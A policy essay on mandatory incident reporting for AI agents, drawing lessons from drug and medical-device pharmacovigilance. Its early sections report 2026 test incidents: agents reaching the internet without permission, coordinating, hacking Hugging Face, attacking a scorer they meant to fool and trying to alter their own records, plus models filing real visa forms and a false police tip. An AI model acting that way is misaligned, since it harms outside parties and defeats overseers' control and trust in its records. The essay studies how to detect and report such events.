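The first serious test of the rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. OpenAI was running them with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what they could do. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the improvised message board took part in the attack, and they obtained some private data, passwords and keys.

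| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, fixes the immediate faults and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
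| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face, the victim, had detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own days before OpenAI, the developer, made the connection. Any report Hugging Face sent to a regulator at that point would have lacked the name of the product, which is one of the four things a drug report needs and which patients can usually read off the packet.

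OpenAI went public a day after finding the cause, which would have met even a 72-hour deadline. But a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make a company find problems sooner. OpenAI admits that the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May.

California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI lost control of its models, but the law requires a loss of control to be reported only if there is also a death or injury. The deception clause comes closer to covering the incident, because the agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, but someone would still have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI itself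 asked California to strengthen the law in August, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

In Europe OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta (2026) doubt in *AI Goes Off Script* that the attack fits the definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, disruption of infrastructure or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches in that definition, but it isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A company that has only days to decide whether to report needs a clearer rule.

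Reporting has also been uneven in practice. OpenAI sent the Commission a report about agents that took over a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But it filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

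Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. In October the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. As of early December, the Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

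The companies may have a defence in the Act's exemption for research, since both attacks happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Drug companies have no such exemption, since they must report serious reactions that occur in trials.

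### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

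METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers and broke in mainly to study the scorer they were trying to fool, not to steal the answers, as first reported. A developer who believed the first reports might have secured the answers without addressing the real motive.

But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose 13 July as the end of the period covered, and it could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigation excluded the incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. So the outside investigators can explain why the agents attacked but not why OpenAI took a week to notice, which matters at least as much for preventing another attack. METR also acknowledges that its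 wish not to deter other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions.

Device makers must keep a file on every reportable event and let the FDA read and copy it. SB 53 has no comparable rule and doesn't require outside auditors, as Pho's article in Mission Local points out. The METR and Redwood report exists because OpenAI chose to give the researchers access.

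### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited a month before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. They call the episode a breakout, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the agent was in a test or training run and not working for a customer. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. EU device law addresses this problem by allowing an incomplete first report.

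Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was running it in a test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa-form case, which also happened while Anthropic was testing its model. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

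Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, also during testing. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months, but almost all of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The company would probably have met a 15-day limit counted from discovery.

These cases are good evidence of how agents can fail, but little evidence of how often such failures affect people like the plumber's customer. Developers keep detailed records of their own tests and search them after a scare, as several did once the Hugging Face attack was public. Nobody has searched customers' use in the same way, so the cases don't show that agents are dangerous only in tests.

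### The White House process

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report incidents like these. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a disclosure process. It is unclear how the government would punish a company that failed to disclose an incident.

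The day after Michael's appointment, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published more precise voluntary practices, which Hoefer summarises. They define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent with planted instructions. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Companies can report both incidents and near misses to the agencies.

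This standard solves a problem with applying the malfunction rule to AI agents. An infusion pump has a specified flow rate, so an engineer can say when it has failed. An agent that accepts any task a user types has no such specification, but its operator can usually say what it was forbidden to do. By this standard, the unauthorised internet access in May was already a control incident, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

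The definition doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, however. The invoice agent had permission to send final demands and to call in the collection agency, so it crossed no boundary when it picked the wrong customer. The federal practices also concern training and evaluation, while the state laws concern deaths and catastrophes, so neither covers everyday harm from agents at work.

### How far to widen the duty

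*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, makes seven recommendations in response to these incidents. It says governments should extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use. They should require independent investigations of the most serious events, require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and specify which data developers must keep. They should also try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan and carry out repairs and share the lessons.

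The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to include near misses in the reporting duty. If OpenAI had been required to report the events of late May within 15 days, the report would have been due by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the attack. OpenAI might not have sent it, because someone first had to recognise what they were seeing. But a legal duty would at least have given the team that noticed a reason to tell the people in charge.

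An agent that oversteps a limit in a tiny fraction of its runs could still produce thousands of reports a day, and a regulator with a small staff might miss the important one. Drug regulators handle millions of reports, but they have had decades to build the staff and software for it. The FDA lets makers of many devices report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. A similar rule might work for agents, with an individual report for a new or serious type of overstep and a count of the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which studied nine safety-critical industries, considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels could work together. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the sorting of incident reports among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years.

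Independent investigations are expensive. The brief study by METR and Redwood took three specialists, six days on site and $400,000 of computing, and it still left out much of what happened. A government could not investigate every overstep this way. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth. This seems right, provided somebody other than the developer decides which incidents are serious and what the investigators may examine.

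Safe-harbour protection is harder to judge. OpenAI's disclosures in July and August were unusually full. In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and around the start of October he served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Hugging Face had already published its own account of the intrusion, so OpenAI might have faced legal action even if it had disclosed nothing. Still, another developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to write down less. Hoefer notes more generally that a plaintiff can learn from a candid report what a company knew and when.

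IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Medical reporting rules offer very little protection. A report is not an admission of fault, but an injured patient can still sue. If reporting also removed a company's liability for the harm itself, developers would have less reason to prevent harm, and victims like Hugging Face would bear the losses. Stronger protection has fewer drawbacks for near misses, because no victim needs compensation. Companies can also keep near misses to themselves more easily than other events, so they are the natural place to try stronger protection.

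All these proposals still rely mainly on developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's law, argues that reporting should extend to everyone in the chain of deployment. A duty on the developer alone would produce almost no reports about open-weight models, because the developer can't observe the copies in use. Matias and Zhang also think a threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to which agents are dangerous, and would instead consider autonomy, setting and access to tools. They note that in June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

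Some evidence suggests that people notice problems that automatic monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a developer that relied only on its own monitors would have missed more than a third of them. Those incidents were faults in running a service, though, and a customer may spot an outage more easily than a subtle mistake by an agent.

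Matias and Zhang recognise that a duty to report can give companies reasons to avoid finding harm or reporting it. They therefore want tools that make reporting cheap, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Cost could determine whether a small deployer reports at all. The owner of the plumbing firm has no compliance department and may not know which model his accounting service uses.

Device law offers a workable compromise by requiring hospitals and nursing homes to report but exempting doctors' private offices. A law on AI agents could similarly require the accounting service to report, because it has many clients and can see the same error at several of them, and let the plumber report voluntarily. The service would still learn of the wrong demand only if the customer complained to the plumber and he passed the complaint on, so she would need a way to report it herself, even without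 knowing the agent's name.

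## Under-reporting and voluntary reports

Doctors sent in twelve forms for around 200 liver injuries from the migraine tablet, or about 6% of cases, which is a typical rate. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%.

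The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For the tablet, that would mean between 4 and 36 forms, so a regulator can't simply multiply the reports by 17 to get the number of injuries. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where 80% went unreported against 95% of all reactions, but the hospital studies showed no such difference. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that Canada had 674 cases over six years of toxic epidermal necrolysis, an unmistakable reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away, and that the national programme received reports of 4% of them.

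### Why people don't report

A voluntary report is sent only if someone notices the harm, suspects the drug, thinks the suspicion is worth reporting and finds the time to report it. The drug is hardest to suspect when the harm is common anyway. The painkiller rofecoxib caused heart attacks, but many of its users had diseases that already put them at risk of heart attacks, so few doctors blamed the drug. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the WHO's database at first held extremely few reports of this harm, and health records could have revealed the problem about four years before the reports did.

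*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies that asked health professionals why they don't report adverse reactions.

| Reason | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report or how, or thinking that only serious reactions count | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time or interest, or putting it off | 85% | 33% |
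| Belief that any drug on sale is well tolerated | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Belief that it is nearly impossible to be sure of the cause | 34% | 34% |
| No form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Worry about confidentiality | 9% | 13% |

Several of these reasons are misunderstandings of the reporting system, which requires only a suspicion. The figures probably make the profession look better than it is, because doctors who ignore questionnaires may well ignore report forms too. In one study only 16% of those invited replied, and none of the 65 studies properly described the people who didn't reply. García-Abeijon and colleagues had carried out a similar review in 2009 and saw little change since.

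### Novelty, publicity and lawsuits

The share of cases that doctors report changes for reasons unrelated to safety, which makes it hard for regulators to compare one year with the next. Reports about a drug tend to rise for its first two years on sale and then fall, which pharmacologists call the Weber effect. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions* also describes a "notoriety effect", in which reports increase after a harm becomes widely known, and a "ripple effect", in which reports about similar drugs increase as well.

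A case in New Zealand shows unusually clearly how notoriety increases reporting. In 2017 the country moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted an average of 6 adverse reaction reports a month before any news coverage. Newspaper stories about unhappy patients raised this to about 25, and four television items later in the year raised it to 79. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24. After the coverage ended, reporting fell back to about its old level.

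MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice or feel more of them. This is plausible, since the authorities described the medicines as pharmaceutically identical. But patients with existing complaints may also have learned from the coverage that they could report them, and report counts alone can't separate the two explanations. One of the television items announced that more than 200 people had already reported reactions, which could have prompted more reports.

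Lawsuits can distort the numbers even more. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, examined FDA reports of bone death in people taking tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the subject of mass litigation in the United States. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of these reports. The odds that a report about this drug mentioned bone death were 158 times those for other drugs, but the figure fell to about 6 when the researchers kept only reports from health professionals. It was about 6 in Canadian data and about 10 in Japanese data, so some association remains, but most of the American figure came from the way people reported.

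Litigation also produces duplicates. A patient may tell her doctor, the drug company and a lawyer, and each can send a report that gets its own case number. Qi and colleagues removed 4.1 million repeated rows from 24.8 million by matching case numbers. They then looked at 12,392 records that showed when the patient took the drug and when she or he fell ill. About one in ten matched another record on the drug, both dates, the patient's sex and the country, so it probably described the same case under a different number. For agents, a run number from the developer's log would identify duplicates, but the plumber's customer doesn't have one to put on her form.

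### What gets people to report

Training has the best evidence of any method for increasing reporting. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled five randomised trials and found that training multiplied the odds of a report by about 4.7, although the effect varied widely between trials. Workshops worked better than telephone calls. The benefit fades with time. Four months after a workshop, the odds of a report were 17 times those of the untrained group, but after sixteen months they were only about 3 times as high. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a similar decline at a medical centre where posters, lectures and reminders had at first produced a very large increase. Nobody can provide yearly workshops for everyone who might receive a letter from an agent, as a hospital can for its nurses.

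An easier way to encourage reports is to mark the products that most need watching. Britain prints an inverted black triangle beside the name of a new medicine, normally for at least five years, to ask for reports of every suspected reaction, however minor. The EU adopted the same symbol in 2013. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) compared reports for 11 substances in the year before and the year after they received the EU mark. Reports did not jump immediately for any of them. Reports on two of the five new drugs rose gradually, by 10% and 13% a month. Reports on the other six substances, which carried the mark because their makers had to run a safety study, stayed level or fell.

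The study couldn't include most new medicines, because they carry the triangle from their first day on sale and so have no earlier year for comparison. It did compare two brands of the same drug, denosumab, and reports rose only for the brand with the triangle. Surveys suggest why the effect is small. Thorne, Bruggink and colleagues (2018), in *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*, questioned 125 cancer clinicians. A quarter didn't know what the triangle was for, and just over half said it made no difference to their reporting. A "new agent" badge on an accounting service would probably do no better unless it came with an easy way to complain.

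Direct reports from patients add information as well as volume. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a comparison of 5,180 patient reports and 20,949 professional reports to the Yellow Card scheme between 2005 and 2007. Patients listed more suspected reactions per report and described them in more detail, and the proportion of serious reports was similar in both groups. A literature review cited in *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that between 11% and 35% of the reactions patients reported did not appear in professionals' voluntary reports.

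Patients also notice different things than doctors do. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* suggests that cancer doctors may give hair loss a low priority because they are watching for reactions that could kill. But the signal for hair loss from the cancer drug docetaxel was far stronger in reports from patients and lawyers during a mass lawsuit than in reports from professionals. A regulator that takes reports from the public therefore has to accept some bias from lawsuits to hear about harms that doctors pass over. It also gets more reports of minor harms. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* suggests that non-serious reports from the public account for most of the growth in the EU's database since the law changed in 2012.

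Easier forms should help, since more than a third of respondents in the studies that asked about it had no form to hand. The Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann doubts that better reporting tools are enough. In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, he argues that doctors care most about the patient in front of them, so reactions should be recorded in that patient's electronic record. This is one doctor's proposal, not a trial result, but it suits agents well. If users could flag a bad action in the agent's log while correcting it, the flag would already contain the version, the time and the steps that led to the action.

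The evidence offers only limited support for promising confidentiality. García-Abeijon and colleagues list confidentiality as a newly identified concern, but it came up in only 6 of the 65 studies. More studies mentioned fear of lawsuits, which confidentiality might also ease. However, the studies surveyed what professionals said, and they don't show that promising confidentiality brings in more reports. A company deciding whether to report its own agent faces a larger legal risk than these professionals do, so the promise may matter more.

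### Reports that nobody outside the FDA could see

A safety report can be filed and still be unavailable to the people who need it. Some years before 2013, a surgical stapler locked up while Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix. He searched the FDA's public device database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. KFF Health News explained the gap in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019). The FDA had allowed some manufacturers to send their reports to an internal database instead of the public one. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one received nearly 10,000.

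The arrangement began around 2000, when about 15 FDA staff were reading thousands of device reports a month, many of them almost identical. The FDA let manufacturers of a few devices with well-known problems send spreadsheets instead, so that reviewers could look for sudden increases. But the programme grew to cover about 100 devices, and the FDA stopped publishing the list. Robert Califf, who led the agency until 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of it. A former device manager said that sales representatives could show doctors the short public record and leave out the rest.

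The FDA maintained that the programme made its reviews more efficient without making them worse. Even if that was true for its own reviewers, surgeons choosing a stapler had only the public figures. In June 2019 the agency released the hidden reports, which numbered 5.7 million by KFF Health News's count. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* puts the total above 6 million. It also says that, after further FDA disclosures, breast implants accounted for more than 350,000 apparent injuries. KFF Health News's *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* later identified 176 deaths in the hidden reports, although the programme was meant to exclude nearly all deaths.

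Ending a reporting exemption can also raise the public count of incidents, even if the product is no less safe. Medtronic reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended, but the staples had not necessarily become worse. If regulators let agent developers send quarterly totals for minor oversteps, they should publish those totals, along with a list of what the totals cover and the date of every rule change.

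### Reading raw counts

The FDA's new system, AEMS, publishes reports in real time, so outsiders can spot a problem, or misread the data, months earlier than before. Users must first accept a disclaimer, which warns that the reports can't show how often an event happens. The law firm Reed Smith, which advises companies on defending lawsuits, expects the other side's experts to misuse the figures anyway and sees the disclaimer as a way to rebut them. The firm has an interest in that view, but the disclaimer is accurate.

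Suppose the public system shows 120 reports of liver injury for one tablet and 40 for another. The first has 2 million users and has been in the news, so people report 20% of its injuries. The second has 200,000 users and has had little publicity, so people report 5%. The first tablet has then caused 600 injuries, or 3 per 10,000 users, and the second has caused 800, or 40 per 10,000. The second tablet's injury rate is about 13 times as high, even though it has a third as many reports. A reader of the database would not see the number of users or the share of injuries reported for either tablet.

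### What AI incident databases count

Public collections of AI incidents have all these weaknesses and draw on a narrower source. The OECD's monitor gathers AI-related news headlines from around the world. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that its entries, too, are typically news events. For example, one entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software describes a department's conduct over time rather than a single system failure. Adding it to an entry about one chatbot conversation gives a total with no clear meaning.

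A rise in these totals could come from more harm, more AI use, more journalists covering the subject or more volunteers sending in links. Sidhu and colleagues mention that the AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. None of the collections records how many times people used the systems involved, so none can give a rate. They are still useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen. But an error like the wrong final demand sent to the plumber's customer would never make the news, and ten thousand such errors might not either if each happened in a different town.

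### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a system designed for such cases. It has three parts:

- people affected by one particular AI system report specific experiences with it
- an administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves
- the administrator acts when the combined reports show certain patterns

For the invoice agent, the accounting service might decide in advance to suspend automatic final demands if customers of more than five firms in a week say they have already paid, even if none of the complaints has been proved.

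This differs from flaw disclosure, in which an outsider tells a developer about a fault, often for a reward, and the developer fixes it and closes the case. A report that an agent mixed up two customers with the same surname might lead to a quick repair. A hundred such complaints might show that the agent makes this mistake mostly with customers called Nguyen or Patel, because so many people share those names, which would make it a problem of discrimination as well as accuracy. Dai and colleagues think a good system should include much of the flaw-disclosure process and add the second and third parts.

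Dai and colleagues compare two American systems to show why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from studying them together. Officials who run the vaccine reporting system, by contrast, look for unusual frequencies across all reports. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in individual cases, and later analysis of the combined reports helped show that the risk was mainly to younger men.

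The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government or charity. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outside body can apply legal or public pressure but sees little beyond the reports. Dai and colleagues cite a hospital system that collected clinicians' feedback on software for writing up appointments and found errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A hospital is well placed to be the administrator because it deals with both the staff and the supplier. The accounting service is in a similar position, except that the people its agent harms are mostly not its customers.

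Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the argument for one relies on comparisons and small studies. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained on social media, but those complaints were funny or alarming enough to spread. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports may be biased, that people may organise to game the system, and that others may never learn it exists. Outside projects also run out of money. The browser extension UberCheats, once praised for checking what drivers were paid, no longer exists.

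### Who would notice an agent's harm

Automatic monitoring doesn't seem able to replace these reports, since people reported 38.3% of cloud-service incidents (Yan and colleagues, 2025, cited by Sidhu and colleagues). That percentage covers only the incidents somebody caught. Hazell and Shakir's studies could estimate what the reporting systems had missed because researchers had looked for unreported reactions in hospitals and general practices. For agents, the equivalent would be to check a random sample of completed tasks for harm and then count how many of the harmful ones had led to a complaint.

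Under-reporting for agents might well be worse than 94%. A patient feels her own symptoms, but the plumber gave the invoices to an agent so that he would not have to look at them. He may learn of a mistake only if it costs him money or a customer complains. The customer has no reason to suspect an agent, much as doctors had no reason to suspect rofecoxib. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, which leaves detection entirely to the people affected.

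A collection agency may be the closest equivalent to the doctor in drug reporting. It handles debts from many firms and could notice that customers of one accounting service dispute their debts unusually often. At present it has little reason to tell anyone, and it may not know that the service uses an AI agent. Banks and credit-reference companies also see many such disputes. A reporting system for agents would benefit from recruiting these businesses, just as drug regulators rely on pharmacists as well as patients.

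Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, recommend that agents identify themselves and indicate which developer is accountable. They also mention an ombudsman that citizens could report AI harms to. If the final demand had carried the service's name, a run number and a link for complaints, the customer could have reported it in a few minutes without knowing anything about the model. Some people who did owe money would use the link to delay paying, and a news story about mistaken debt letters would probably prompt many complaints about correct ones. The service could use the run number to check each complaint against its log and the firm's bank statement.

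An identifier on a letter can't help people report a harm if they never receive one. If an agent sorting job applications discards a good one, the applicant hears nothing, like most applicants, and only someone who compares the agent's decisions with the applications will find the mistake.

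## Deciding whether the product caused the harm

To decide whether a drug caused a harm, regulators start from the report, which needs four things: an event, a suspect drug, a patient and a reporter. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in March 2026, requires little information to identify the patient and reporter. The patient's sex or age group is enough, and the reporter can stay anonymous as long as the company knows that a real person sent the report. These details help staff recognise duplicates and ask further questions. A statement that twenty patients fell ill doesn't qualify because it describes none of them individually, and a social media username alone isn't enough. If a pharmacist catches a medication error before it reaches anyone, the report needs no patient.

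The plumber's customer can't name the agent, so her complaint would fail the requirement to identify the product. A drug company that receives an incomplete report has to look for the missing details. A body collecting complaints about agents would have to do the same, probably starting with the letter she received.

### Shared terms and product codes

One doctor may report a liver injury as "jaundice", another as "hepatitis", and a patient may write that her eyes went yellow. To find such reports together, companies and regulators code them in MedDRA, a medical dictionary with five levels, from very specific phrases to 27 broad classes. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) explains that a term can belong to more than one class and that ready-made searches collect all the terms for one condition. An analyst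 studying the migraine tablet can therefore find reports of liver injury without guessing every word a reporter might have used.

The dictionary changes twice a year. The edition of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, so its maintainers, who employ O'Hare and colleagues, added 68 in an extra release that April. AI incident collections have no equivalent. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to every entry. They also warn that a scheme based on types of technology goes out of date quickly. One designed before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

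Device regulators also separate what went wrong from why. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum publishes one set of codes for the device's problem and others for the component involved, the type of investigation and its findings (IMDRF, 2024). A hospital can report on the first day that an infusion pump stopped, and the manufacturer can add weeks later that the battery was faulty. For AI agents, "deleted data" would be a problem and "ambiguous instruction" a finding, so people could report an incident without having to guess its cause.

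Product codes help investigators narrow down the cause. If all twelve liver reports named the same batch of tablets, investigators would suspect contamination at the factory, and the company could recall that batch alone. If the reports named twelve different batches, they would suspect the drug itself. Most medical devices sold in the United States carry a "unique device identifier", which has two parts, according to the FDA's *UDI Basics*. The fixed part identifies the company and the model or version, and the variable part can give the batch, serial number and dates. The FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2013) said that these codes would help the agency identify the device involved in a report.

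An agent needs both parts too. The fixed part would cover the model version, the standing instructions, the surrounding software and the tools, and the variable part would identify the run. The model's name isn't enough, because a deployer can rewrite the instructions without changing the model. Sidhu and colleagues found that the proposed reporting forms differ in what they record. The European Commission's form has fields for a serial or batch number and the software version, while the OECD's focuses more on how the system was being used and how autonomous it was. An investigator would want all of this information.

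### Judging one patient's case

Assessors then consider whether the timing fits, whether anything else could explain the illness, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took it again. They can use the answers to place the case in one of six categories under the WHO-UMC system, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed with the countries in the WHO programme.

| Category | Roughly what it requires |
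|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping, and a positive rechallenge if one is needed |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, recovery after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | More data needed before anyone can judge |
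| Unassessable | Missing or contradictory information that nobody can supply |

The woman with the injured liver falls under "possible", because she was also taking paracetamol.

Other assessors use a ten-question points scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. An answer of "don't know" always scores 0. The table shows the scores for the woman and for the man who restarted the tablet on his own and fell ill again. His score assumes that he took no other medicines and that tests ruled out other causes.

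| Question | Yes | No | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping it? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Did the event return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
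| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **3** | **8** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". The woman's case is therefore "possible". If her doctor could rule out paracetamol, her answer to question 5 would score +2 instead of −1, and her new total of 6 would make the case "probable". The scale also gives her a point for recovering after she stopped the tablet, even if she stopped the paracetamol on the same day and stopping either drug could explain her recovery.

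The man's evidence is about as good as evidence from one patient gets, yet his score is one point short of definite. He would gain that point under question 1 once other reports had established that the tablet injures livers, so new reactions, the ones regulators most want to find, score lower than known ones. An assessor who counted his first illness under question 9 would also give him the point. The scale also handles missing information badly, because a report with no useful details scores 0 and is classed as doubtful, whereas under the WHO-UMC system it would be classed as unassessable.

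Still, the scale makes assessors more consistent. In Naranjo's test, two physicians and four pharmacists first judged 63 cases without it, and pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of the cases. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. When the same people used the scale some weeks later, kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86, according to Medical Algorithms' *Adverse drug reaction probability scale*. Higher agreement does not show that their answers were right.

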